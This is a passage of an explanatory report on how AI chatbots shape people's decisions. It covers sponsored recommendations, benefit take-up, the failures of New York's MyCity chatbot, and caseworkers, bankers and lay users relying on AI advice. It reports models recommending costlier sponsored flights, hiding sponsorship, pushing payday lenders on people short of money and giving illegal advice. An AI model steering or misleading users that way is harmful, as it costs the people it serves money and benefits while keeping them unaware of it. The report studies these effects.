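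When the chatbots hid their aim, 14.6 percent of people noticed any bias, which is not significantly more than in the two placement groups. Counting only people who named the right books, the figure was 9.5 percent. But the share of people choosing sponsored books also fell, from 41 points above the 20 percent expected by chance to 21 points above it, as the chatbots wrote more evenly about the other books. An operator may not think concealment worthwhile, since fewer than a quarter of people noticed the bias even when the chatbots did not hide their aim.

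A label can also fail because people don't notice it. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), which appeared in a journal in December 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people do everyday tasks, such as making a meal plan, with a chatbot. One version had no advertisements, another worked them into its replies without disclosing them, and a third worked them in but put a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained one. About half of the 58 people with the link said they hadn't noticed it. Between 67 and 88 percent of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising.

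People also rated replies with undisclosed advertising as more credible and helpful than ordinary ones, at least with GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models in the study. These ratings are imprecise because each combination of model and version had only about 30 people. Tang and Shin (2026) write in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that the chatbots influenced people's choices about products. Many participants said the same, but the study measured perceptions, not purchases.

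### Seven conflicts of interest

Salvi and colleagues explicitly told their chatbots to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond to a milder request, using only simulated customers. They drew on American advertising rules and the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation to write seven scenarios in which the company and the customer want different things. The right-hand column groups the scenarios by how the chatbot could steer the customer.

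| Situation | What would benefit the company | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, with the sponsored one dearer | Recommending the dearer one | Routing |
| The customer asks to buy an unsponsored product | Bringing up a sponsored alternative | Routing |
| The customer wants information about both products | Flowery language or lies about the sponsored one | Framing, or plain deception |
| The model recommends a sponsored product | Not mentioning the sponsorship | Omission |
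| The sponsored product has a flaw | Leaving out the flaw | Omission |
| The model can do a task itself | Sending the customer to a paid service | Routing |
| A sponsor sells a harmful service | Recommending it | Routing |

Some scenarios combine several means. A reply that recommends the dearer product and never mentions the cheaper one is also an omission.

In most of their tests, Wu and colleagues had a model act as a travel assistant for a customer who needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $699. The researchers asked the model to prioritise sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Of the 23 models they tested on this choice, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

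The next table shows results for five models as percentages. These are averaged over customer types and, where the researchers tested both, over runs with and without reasoning before the reply. The last three columns cover only replies that mentioned a sponsored flight after the customer had asked to book a different one.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Interrupted the purchase | Praised the sponsored flight more | Hid the price | Hid the sponsorship |
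|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 83 | 100 | 96 | 0 | 37 |
| Qwen 3 Next (Alibaba) | 70 | 71 | 64 | 24 | 69 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 50 | 88 | 36 | 3 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37 | 80 | 19 | 0 | 70 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 28 | 74 | 2 | 0 | 98 |

The 74 percent figure for Claude comes from the paper's detailed results. The paper's text gives 28 percent for poorer customers and 50 percent for richer ones.

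The models' ranking depends on the behaviour measured. Claude was the least likely of the five to recommend the more expensive flight and almost never praised it more than the cheaper one, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Mostly older models hid the price, such as GPT-3.5 (92 percent) and Claude 3 Haiku (87 percent). The interruptions look worst in the table but probably matter least, because a customer who sees that the sponsored alternative costs twice as much can refuse it.

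As in Dana's conversation, none of this involved a lie: Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight.

### Customers' money and the company's commission

The models didn't treat all customers alike. On average, they recommended the dearer flight 64 percent of the time to customers with well-paid jobs, such as surgeons, and 49 percent of the time to those in less secure circumstances, such as warehouse workers. To look at this more closely, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the company's commission and fitted this equation to each model's recommendations:

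$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and the unsponsored flight, $w$ is the customer's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets the model's baseline tendency. A high $\beta$ means the model is less likely to recommend the sponsored flight when the extra cost is large relative to the customer's wealth, and a high $\gamma$ means it responds to the size of the commission.

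When $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are scaled to be comparable, Gemini 3 Pro had a $\beta$ of 2.57 and a $\gamma$ of 0.01, while GPT-5.1 with reasoning had 0.81 and 0.35. Most models responded more to the customer's means than to the commission, although the equation explains little of the variation in their recommendations. A model may therefore slant its advice because its instructions name a sponsor, even if the sponsor pays very little.

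The models only partly accounted for what customers could afford. They recommended the more expensive flight 21 percent of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper one, and 32 percent of the time when customers could afford neither.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest, which worked at least partly for many of them. But with this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time, far more than without it. An operator therefore can't assume that such an instruction will protect customers, and has to test it on the model it uses. All of these models have successors, which may behave differently.

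### Payday loans

One scenario involves a loan. The simulated customer describes a money problem and asks what to do. For example, they are a few hundred dollars short when rent is due, or they can't pay for a younger brother's insulin. The model is instructed to promote two named payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at high cost, when it believes this is necessary for the user's benefit.

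A model could have followed those instructions exactly without ever mentioning a lender. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested one in at most 1 percent of replies. The nine other models Wu and colleagues tested all did so more than 60 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100 percent when using little or no reasoning.

This is routing in a credit decision, and it could be expensive for someone with rent due in a few days. However, the test counts suggestions and does not measure whether anyone takes out a loan. A real borrower might already know about payday lenders or find a better option in the same reply.

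The models were less harmful when they could do the job themselves. In one test, they were asked for help with a maths problem, and their instructions named paid study services as sponsors. Every model solved the problem, but several then promoted a service anyway, including Grok 4.1 Fast in 47 percent of replies and Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent.

### From instructions to choices

Wu and colleagues show how an operator's instructions change what a model says, and Salvi and colleagues show how the model's statements change what people choose. Multiplying the two studies' percentages would not give a valid estimate of the overall effect, because the tasks, prices and instructions all differ.

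Wu and colleagues found huge differences between models, while Salvi and colleagues found no significant ones, even though both tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The most likely explanation is that the instructions differed in strength. A model's own tendencies show much more under a mild request than under a direct order to persuade. It probably also matters that promoting a novel is harmless. And with only about 80 people per model in each group, Salvi and colleagues' book experiment could have missed differences of about 15 points.

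If this is right, choosing a well-behaved model protects customers better from an operator's vague preference for certain products than from a determined sales campaign.

It is unknown how far these results apply to mortgages. A borrower has weeks to decide, and may compare other offers and read the documents, all of which should weaken a chatbot's influence. But a mortgage is much harder to judge than a novel, which gives people more reason to rely on advice. The fund experiment doesn't settle the question, because a wrong choice in it cost only pennies.

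Both sets of researchers also told the models whom to favour. Their results therefore can't show how often real operators do this.

### Advertising in today's assistants

According to Notebookcheck (2026), ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and about half a year later businesses in seven countries could book them. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free and Go plans, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu plans or for accounts that the company identifies as belonging to under-18s.

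In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the answers and are labelled and kept separate from them. During the test, OpenAI matched ads to the conversation's topic, past chats and past interactions with ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes narrower targeting based on the current question, rough location and type of device.

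Tang and Shin report that Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now Copilot, in 2023, that Google has experimented with them in its chatbot, and that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt response* (2026), Anthropic has advertised that its assistant, Claude, has no ads.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, ads in ChatGPT are closer to the placement groups in the book experiment than to the persuasion groups, and the 61 percent figure doesn't apply to them. A fee for each borrower an assistant refers to a lender would create a more direct conflict of interest, but Experian's loan shopping inside ChatGPT doesn't by itself show that OpenAI earns one.

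A bank's own assistant can have a conflict of interest even without advertisers or referral fees. The bank can instruct it to favour the most profitable loan, and a "Sponsored" label would not help customers identify that loan because every loan on offer is the bank's own. Rules on adviser pay address a similar conflict among human mortgage advisers.

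## Benefits: how information and help change who claims

A public agency earns no commission when someone claims a benefit, so an AI agent that answers questions about benefits usually has no sponsor to favour. It can still affect who gets the money, because most American benefits go only to people who apply. Someone who hasn't heard of a benefit goes without it, just like someone who fails the eligibility test.

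Two field experiments in real benefit programs measured how much information and help affect who claims when the eligibility rules stay the same. One used letters and phone calls, and the other used only letters. Neither used a chatbot.

### Letters and phone help for food assistance

In 2012, only 42 percent of eligible older Americans received food assistance through SNAP (food stamps), compared with 83 percent of eligible people overall. Older people who qualified could get about $1,500 a year on average, or 15 percent of household income. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied 31,888 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but not SNAP. The two programmes have similar income limits, so most of these people probably qualified for SNAP too.

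The researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups. The first group heard nothing. The second got a letter from the state's human services department, which said that they might qualify, that thousands of older Pennsylvanians were getting an average of $119 a month, and that they could phone the department to apply. The third got an almost identical letter with the phone number of Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Its staff asked callers about their income and expenses, filled in the application, explained which documents the state needed, and usually submitted everything. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

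The table shows outcomes nine months later as percentages, with the last row given as a percentage of applicants. The main comparison covers 26,573 people because it excludes the half of the letter-only group that got other versions of the mailing.

| Outcome | No contact | Letter | Letter and phone help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number in the letter | n/a | 28.9 | 30.1 |
| Applied for SNAP | 7.7 | 14.7 | 23.8 |
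| Enrolled in SNAP | 5.8 | 10.5 | 17.6 |
| Had their application rejected | 23.3 | 26.6 | 25.5 |

The letter alone raised enrolment by 4.7 percentage points, nearly doubling it, and the letter with phone help tripled it. The effect of the letter alone is more than three times the average DellaVigna and Linos found for government nudges. The state rejected about a quarter of applications in every group, so most of the extra applicants were already entitled to SNAP. For every 100 people contacted, the letter with help led to about 16 more applications and 12 more awards.

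The difference between the two letters shows the effect of routing unusually clearly. About the same share of people called in response to each letter, but 45 percent of callers enrolled when the non-profit answered and only 23 percent when the department did. Changing the phone number therefore determined whether about 7 in every 100 people received SNAP. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found no significant differences between individual members of the non-profit's staff, which suggests that the help mattered more than how persuasive any one helper was.

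However, the people who enrolled because of the letters were less needy than those who enrolled without any contact. They qualified for smaller payments, had been healthier, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The roughly 70 percent who never called looked needier on all these measures.

### Nine changes to a tax-credit notice

The Pennsylvania experiment compared people who got a letter with people who didn't. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) sent everyone a letter and varied only the wording and layout. They worked with the IRS, the American tax authority, on the earned income tax credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers. The letters went to 35,050 Californians who appeared eligible for the credit but had not claimed it on their 2009 tax return or after a first reminder.

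Each person got a notice, a worksheet and a stamped return envelope, and only had to complete, sign and return the worksheet to claim. Of the people who got a simple, one-sided notice in large type and a short worksheet, 23 percent claimed. Only 14 percent claimed when they got a longer worksheet and a denser notice, close to the one the IRS had already sent them. When the simple notice also gave the maximum benefit in its headline, 31 percent claimed. The most effective mailing brought in more than twice as many claims as the least effective, although the rules and the amounts owed were the same.

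Bhargava and Manoli also estimated the effect of each change separately. None of the four smallest effects reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the effect of the time estimate comes close.

| Change to the simple mailing | Effect on claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maximum benefit in the headline | +7.7 |
| Promise of no penalty for honest mistakes | +0.4 |
| "Good news" message on the envelope | −0.7 |
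| Headline presenting the credit as a reward for work | −0.7 |
| Headline giving the time needed for the worksheet | −1.3 |
| Extra page explaining the credit | −3.6 |
| Longer worksheet | −4.0 |
| Headline stating that four in five people claim | −4.2 |
| Denser, two-sided notice | −6.1 |

The longer worksheet asked about conditions that everyone in the sample met, so the extra questions could not have ruled anyone out. But in a separate online survey, people who saw the longer worksheet rated their chance of being eligible 7 points lower on a 100-point scale. Some people apparently take a long list of questions as a sign that they won't qualify.

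Several of these results would have been hard to predict. Dana's assistant mentioned what most customers do, and a similar message here reduced claims, even though it sounds persuasive. Among people with children, a headline figure of $3,043 raised claims by 13 points, while figures above $5,000 raised them by only about 5 points. An agency that wants its chatbot to help people claim therefore has to test the replies rather than just pick the ones that sound encouraging.

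The effects may differ in size for other claimants. Everyone in the sample had already passed up two chances to claim, and those who then did were owed an average of $511, compared with $2,185 for all recipients of the credit. The two experiments also suggest that different groups gain from better information. In California, simpler mailings particularly helped the lowest earners among people with children, whereas the Pennsylvania letters mostly brought in people who were less needy than the usual applicants.

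### From letters to chatbots

Both experiments show that information can determine who receives a benefit even when the rules stay the same. This should also be true of information from a chatbot, though the percentages will probably differ.

A chatbot may have less effect than Pennsylvania's outreach because people have to ask it a question first. Pennsylvania used its Medicaid records to find people who were likely to qualify for SNAP and wrote to them. A chatbot that only provides information is also more like the letter than the phone help, since it can explain a form but can't submit one.

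On the other hand, most people who got the Pennsylvania letters never responded, whereas someone chatting with an AI agent has already made contact. The outcome for callers depended heavily on who answered the phone. An AI agent could also do much of the non-profit's work, such as asking about expenses and listing documents.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

The letters in both experiments were also accurate, which a chatbot's answers may not be. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that used Microsoft's AI services as part of MyCity, its website for city services. In its announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the city promised business owners easier access to "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. The chatbot wasn't meant for people claiming benefits, but some of its mistakes concerned them.

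The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), which republishes a news investigation from March 2024, lists many of these mistakes. The chatbot told users that restaurants could refuse cash, employers could take workers' tips and landlords could lock out tenants. It also said landlords could refuse tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal benefit that helps people on low incomes pay rent. Refusing these tenants is illegal in New York City, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives.

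The answers were inconsistent. One reporter at The Markup was once told, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers, and Quartz also got the right answer. But when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer.

A landlord who believed the chatbot could have turned away a tenant who had already completed the process of getting a voucher. The tenant would never have seen the conversation, so a disclaimer on the chatbot's page could not have warned her. The Markup noted that it was hard to tell whether anyone had acted on the false answers.

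From the start, a small note on the page warned that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", while the same page described it as a source of official business information. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city responded to the investigation by adding a more prominent warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. After that, the chatbot told a reporter who asked that it was suitable for professional business advice.

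Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems and kept the chatbot online. The city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions that the chatbot would take, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, about 22 months after the investigation appeared. (Mamdani's administration now wants companies' chatbots to offer customers a person to talk to, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.)

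### GOV.UK Chat

The British government tested its own chatbot much more thoroughly before launching it. GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, became available in the government's phone app in 2026. People can ask it about anything from passports to childcare, and benefits are one of the most popular topics. It answers only from guidance on the government's website and links to the pages it used.

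*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service team that built the chatbot, describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest tests to 90 percent, and the chatbot now answers 88 percent of questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure counts only questions that got an answer, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer.

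The team judges accuracy fairly strictly, counting an answer as inaccurate if it falls short of the standards for published guidance. Its assessors catch some omissions this way, since many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the user's question.

The chatbot declines questions outside government guidance. It also doesn't give personal advice. Software sorts users' messages by type, and people who ask for advice get a suggestion of where to go next. During the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had worded a question, so the team had the chatbot ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. If official guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer.

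The tool couldn't hand users over to a person when the team published these results, although some people in the pilots had wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their details. The team plans to add this in the longer term. The government promised in its launch statement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026), that helplines will remain available.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organisation that works on tax for people on low incomes, ran its own small test of the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy on tax questions seems lower than 90 percent. One question concerned the winter fuel payment, which people have to pay back if their total taxable income is over £35,000. The user said they had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to return the money. The chatbot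 began with a confident no, although other income could have taken the person over the limit. Further down, it suggested checking this and linked to the right guidance, but anyone who stopped after the first sentence could have been misled.

None of these tests measured how often the chatbot leaves out a benefit that the user could claim but did not ask about. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the system. The closest to this is "factual completeness", which requires an answer to include all necessary details. That could cover benefits the user did not ask about, but the description doesn't mention them.

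Broad questions make the problem less likely. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* gives the example of a new parent who asks how the government can help, which invites an answer about several kinds of support. A question about one named benefit is less likely to prompt an answer that mentions others. Some people may not know what to ask. In August 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* named helping users with their first question as the next priority.

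### A correct answer and a missed benefit

Suppose Ruth, who is 68 and lives in Pennsylvania, asks a state chatbot whether she qualifies for Medicaid. It correctly tells her that she does and links to the form, and the state approves her application. She also qualifies for $119 a month from SNAP, but she didn't ask about food and the chatbot didn't mention it. Pennsylvania usually approves SNAP for older people for three years at a time, and over that period Ruth misses out on $4,284.

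If Ruth had applied for SNAP and the state had turned her down, it would have had to send her a notice with the reason, and she could have asked for a hearing. Because she never applied, the state made no decision that she could appeal. She can still apply if she hears about SNAP later, but she won't get benefits for the months before she applies.

Nobody else is likely to notice, either. As with Dana's loan, the transcript contains nothing false, and the state's records would look the same if Ruth had known about SNAP and decided not to apply. To find cases like hers, an evaluator would have to know what each person was entitled to before reading the conversation.

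Ruth's case clearly meets the second part of the test for a de facto decision, but it is harder to tell whether it meets the first. In the Pennsylvania experiment, most people who got a letter about SNAP still didn't enrol. The letter changed the outcome for about 5 in 100 people, and the letter with phone help for about 12 in 100. If a chatbot had similar effects, mentioning SNAP to 1,000 people like Ruth would lead to roughly 50 to 120 more awards. Leaving it out would determine whether those people got SNAP, but nobody could tell whether Ruth was one of them.

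A defender of the chatbot could also argue that it left her no worse off, since she wasn't getting SNAP before the conversation and might have missed it on the state's website too. That is fair if the chatbot replaces a web search, but less so if it replaces a phone call to someone who would have asked about her income and expenses. Some pilot users of GOV.UK Chat said it saved them a call to a government department, but the evaluation doesn't show what those calls would have told them.

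If the chatbot mentions every benefit that might apply, or asks a long series of questions, it could put people off the benefit they came for. The extra page in the California experiment reduced claims, and so did the longer worksheet. A short message that Ruth may also qualify for SNAP, with the likely monthly amount and an offer to help with the form, would be closer to what worked in the two experiments, although neither tested this in a conversation.

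## Bank staff and caseworkers who receive a machine's recommendation

A caseworker reading Ruth's file might have mentioned SNAP even though the chatbot didn't. Many organisations have a machine make recommendations and a member of staff make the final decision, and they count on the staff member to catch the machine's mistakes. The simplest measure of whether staff do this is the override rate, the share of machine recommendations that the responsible person changes. It is a poor measure by itself because a low rate can mean either that nobody is checking or that the machine is usually right.

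### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. The program gave between 0 and 8 points to each answer and to details such as age, disability and time out of work, then computed a profile from the total. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2 percent of people ended up in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

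The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and people in profile III could apply for very little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people in this profile also had no right of appeal.

Officially, the program only advised clerks, who made the final decision. Clerks reportedly changed the computed profile in about 0.58 percent of cases. Neither HIIG nor GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives an override rate, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But both report that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision maker, which would lead to a low override rate.

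Clerks had little reason to challenge the software's result. Job centres were short of staff, the rules made it difficult to change a profile, and accepting the result let a clerk move on to the next person. A clerk who challenged it might still have had nothing better to offer, since in 2011, before the scheme began, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any employment programme. The ministry had introduced the profiles partly to regain control over who got those places, so a clerk who often disagreed with the software was also working against that aim.

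Trust in the program can't be the whole explanation. In an official evaluation that GISWatch cites, 44 percent of job-centre staff called it useless in their everyday work.

The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick from a fixed list of answers, with 22 choices for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who had learned which answers led to which profile could have picked a different answer before the program computed the profile, and the records would show no override. So the cases outside the 0.58 percent probably include a few in which clerks steered the result, along with those in which they deferred to the computer.

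The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, campaigned against the scheme and persuaded the country's Human Rights Commissioner to take it to the Constitutional Court. According to GISWatch, the court ruled in 2018 against the law behind the profiles, and the government dropped them a year later. The court based its ruling on procedural failings in data protection, not on whether the clerks were really making the decisions.

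### Machine advice and expert advice

Nobody knows how often the Polish clerks would have chosen the same profile on their own. Experiments can answer that kind of question, and some of them seem to contradict the picture of staff who defer to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. Everyone received a prediction that conflicted with other information, and the researchers attributed it to an algorithm for some people and to a human expert for others. (The algorithm produced a prediction and did not converse.)

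People followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias. That is a fair reading of their comparison, but the comparison does not show whether staff check the advice they receive. If people deferred equally to experts and algorithms, the experiment would show no difference, even though the adviser would decide the outcome in both cases.

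In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice about a person when it matched a stereotype about that person's group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or from the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more careful. With one positive result and one null result, the effect is uncertain. If it is real, a human check could make outcomes less fair, because reviewers would correct the machine mainly when it favoured people they already distrusted.

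### Caseworkers answering questions about food assistance

A more direct test is to give staff right and wrong suggestions and see what they do with each. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for a dozen or more programmes and had about four years of experience on average.

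Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. In one, an older client wanted to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income. She can, but a younger client without a disability could not. The researchers based the questions on errors that government auditors had found in real SNAP cases, so they were harder than average. The 31 caseworkers in the control group answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The suggestions were written in advance, so the researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53 and 100 percent.

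Help from a chatbot raised caseworkers' average accuracy at every level of chatbot accuracy the researchers tested. Working alone, caseworkers got 49 percent right. They got 57 percent right with a chatbot that was right 53 to 73 percent of the time, 73 percent with one that was right 80 to 93 percent of the time, and 76 percent with one that was right at least 96 percent of the time.

The damage from wrong suggestions is visible only in the results for individual questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column is the steering effect, in percentage points.

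| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0 | 85.4 | 29.7 | 55.7 |
| Medium (11) | 53.9 | 79.1 | 22.2 | 56.9 |
| Hard (20) | 22.4 | 67.7 | 13.2 | 54.5 |
| All 35 | 38.0 | 72.9 | 18.5 | 54.4 |

Most caseworkers knew the answers to the easy questions, but a wrong suggestion still led more than half of those who knew the answer to get it wrong. There were only four such questions, and the researchers sorted questions by how well the control group had done, which tends to exaggerate the drop on the easy ones. The steering effect, which doesn't depend on the control group, was about 55 points at every level of difficulty. That is close to the 53 points in the fund experiment, even though the caseworkers were trained and working in their own field.

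It is odd that the effect was so steady. One would expect caseworkers to lean on the chatbot when a question was hard and ignore it when they knew the rule. A simple model fits better. Suppose they followed 55 percent of the suggestions regardless of quality, and otherwise answered as they would have alone. If the chatbot is right with probability $c$ and the caseworker with probability $a$, then

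$$\text{accuracy} = 0.55\,c + 0.45\,a$$

With $a$ at 49 percent, this predicts 57 percent correct for the weakest group of chatbots, 70 percent for the middle group and 76 percent for the best, taking the midpoint of each range. The caseworkers actually scored 57, 73 and 76. (This is a rough calculation and not one from the paper.)

The model is also another way to explain what Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". They found that once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80 percent, caseworkers' accuracy fell increasingly behind it. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65 percent right, though following it every time would have given them 100 percent. Gosciak and colleagues attributed the gap to a lack of trust. But people who follow a fixed share of suggestions will fall further behind as the chatbot improves, even if they trust it as much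 as before. The same habit makes them accept too many wrong suggestions and reject too many right ones.

The caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. Their years of experience were only weakly related to how well they did.

None of these caseworkers decides who gets SNAP. A government worker checks each application later and may catch a mistake. But if a caseworker wrongly tells a client that she doesn't qualify, she may not apply, and then nobody checks, as in Ruth's case.

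In real use, unlike in the experiment, caseworkers would have to write their own questions and could look things up. Only about half of the test questions resembled their daily work, and 37 percent of participants failed an attention check, although their scores were not significantly lower. Real chatbots also make more mistakes when they have to answer in their own words. A chatbot that Nava, which employs one of the paper's authors, had built for these caseworkers got 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions right and 76 percent of a smaller set of open-ended ones. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week trial of a chatbot in Los Angeles, in which caseworkers tended to use it less over time.

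### Bankers with the final say

In a similar test, bank staff appeared more independent, though not more accurate. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which was run in 2021 with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The AI was a prediction model, not a chatbot, trained on about a million old loans to estimate the risk that a borrower would default. It was right about 73 percent of the time.

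Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans. They first rated the risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating, and then gave their final answers. Each could earn €10 if a randomly chosen final recommendation was right, and another €10 if a randomly chosen initial one was right.

The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30 percent of cases, about fifty times the override rate reported from Poland. Some of these differences may not have been deliberate, because the bankers saw only the AI's risk rating and not its recommendation. Their recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but this difference is not statistically significant. The uncertainty ranges from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better.

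With only two possible recommendations, one side must be right whenever the two disagree. In every 100 cases, the bankers were right in about 13 or 14 of the 30 disagreements and the AI in the other 16 or 17. The bankers would have done about as well by flipping a coin in each disagreement. Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, but the bankers did not work as a check on it either. A regulator who saw only the 30 percent disagreement rate would probably have thought that the check was working well.

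Customers responded differently when a banker was involved in the advice. Research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches and gave each €100 to invest, or not, in each of ten loans. The customers made each decision once alone and once after receiving advice. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. At least about one in ten customers would be paid according to one of their decisions.

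Customers were 15.5 points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had been involved. Part of the advice differed between the groups, but on the four loans where it was identical, customers followed it 79 percent of the time with a banker and 68 percent without. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and a non-significant 9 points for safer ones. A third group, which received the banker's advice with no mention of the AI, followed it about as often as the group that knew about both, so customers were apparently not following the advice more because it came from two advisers. In a later online experiment with 100 people, Yang and colleagues found that the banker's presence increased reliance on the advice mainly by making people more comfortable relying on it.

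In the fund experiment, a bank's name on the chatbot had no clear effect on what investors chose. Here, a banker's name on an AI's advice did have an effect, although it didn't make the advice more accurate. If Dana's assistant had told her that a loan officer had approved its suggestion, she might have been even less inclined to ask about other loans.

These customers benefited because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate a 45 percent gain in payoffs, though their method can exaggerate differences when some payoffs are close to zero, as can happen when borrowers default. They also warn that customers could lose money in the same way if the AI were unreliable.

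### Reasoning problems with an unreliable assistant

Customers and claimants usually have no duty to check advice, so it also matters what people do with a language model's wrong answers when nobody has asked them to review its work. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with about 1,300 people, who each answered seven short problems, each of which had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The correct answer is five cents, though ten cents comes to mind first.

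An assistant built on GPT-4o appeared next to each problem, and people could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory. Those with access to an AI assistant consulted it on just over half of the problems. When it was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer instead of working one out.

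The 80 percent figure overstates how much the assistant changed people's answers, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and people who consult an assistant are more likely to be stuck. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't gives a cleaner measure. Accuracy was 46 percent without the assistant, 71 percent with access to it when it was right, and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Access to a wrong assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and the gap between a right and a wrong assistant was about 40 points, even though people didn't use the assistant almost half of the time.

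People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of its advice was wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the assistant made more mistakes. This matters for the second part of the test for a de facto decision, because someone who feels surer after bad advice is unlikely to look for the error.

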